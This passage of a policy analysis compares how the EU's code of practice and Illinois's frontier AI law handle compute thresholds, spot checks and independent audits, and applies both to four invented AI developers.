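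### Gaps, overlapping duties and routine audits

A FLOP threshold by itself ignores the models below it. Designation and spot checks can cover those on the market, because a regulator can test them without the developer's help, but they work poorly for small models that a company keeps to itself. Both also take staff time, and a regulator struggling with the models above the threshold will be tempted to drop the spot checks first. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of spot checks every year.

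The duties could also become too much, since Alder would have to give notice, run tests, write reports and host auditors, perhaps separately in several jurisdictions. The experts whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick and reliable way to contest it.

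The code limits some of the repetition. A provider can refer to reports it has already sent, cover several related models in one report and reuse assessments that are still appropriate. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail. A provider doesn't have to follow the code's security measures for a model less capable than one that anyone can download, which could help Cedar. These provisions help within the EU, but they don't require American authorities to accept the same paperwork.

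Audits could also become a formality. Brundage and colleagues warn that a threshold that suddenly creates a lot of demand for audits may encourage auditors to produce a lot of poor work. In the illustration, testing before auditing reduces the number of audits from 100 to 24, so the few qualified auditors can spend more time on each. Auditors who expect to find a problem are also less likely to treat the visit as routine.

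That doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please a paying client. Selecting companies by their test results also gives them a new incentive to withhold information, because a company audited only after a bad result may see the auditor as an accuser. Randomly auditing a few companies with good results would reduce the stigma of being audited and show whether the tests were missing dangerous models.

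### What the EU and Illinois actually do

The EU has most of the early stages of this process, while Illinois has the audit.

| Stage | EU | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | Yes, within two weeks of knowing | No, although large developers must register each year |
| Tests during training | Under the voluntary code | Left largely to the developer's own framework |
| Results determine the depth of examination | Under the code, but the developer decides | No, every large developer gets a yearly audit |
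| Independent audit | No, although the AI Office can order an evaluation | Yes, from 2028 |
| Route in for models below the threshold | Designation | None |
| Updating the threshold | By the Commission | By the legislature, with yearly recommendations from 2029 |

The EU's code sets deadlines for the checks that follow a developer's first notice to the Commission. A signatory must finalise its risk framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It must complete a full risk assessment before release and normally give the AI Office its report by then, including any available reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months unless little has changed. The code fairly closely follows the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Training compute brings a model within the code's scope,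 and signatories then generally define levels of systemic risk by capability and may add estimates of risk.

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements for risk frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on its premises.

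The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. A bad report doesn't block a release. If the company commits a violation, such as breaking its own framework, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the publicity may well matter more than the fine.

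Illinois lets each company define dangerous capabilities in its own framework, so an auditor could certify a weak framework. The framework and audit requirements both begin on 1 January 2028, so auditors may have little practice to examine in some of the first audits.

DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal regime in place of its own rules only if that regime also requires independent audits.

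The EU and Illinois would treat the four invented companies differently. Both would cover Alder, assuming its revenue is above $500 million. Illinois's law wouldn't cover Birch, and the EU's would cover it only if the EU designated its model. Cedar would have to notify the Commission because it used 40% of the original model's compute, which is above the EU's one-third threshold. Its total compute is below the Illinois threshold. Dogwood could argue that the EU's law doesn't cover its internal model. In Illinois, if its revenue is high enough, it would need a yearly audit and, every three months, would normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

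From 2028, the AI Office will be able to read the public versions of the Illinois audits, many of which will cover companies it also supervises. If an auditor found weak security or a poorly run testing programme, the Office would have a good reason to use its own power to evaluate that company's models.
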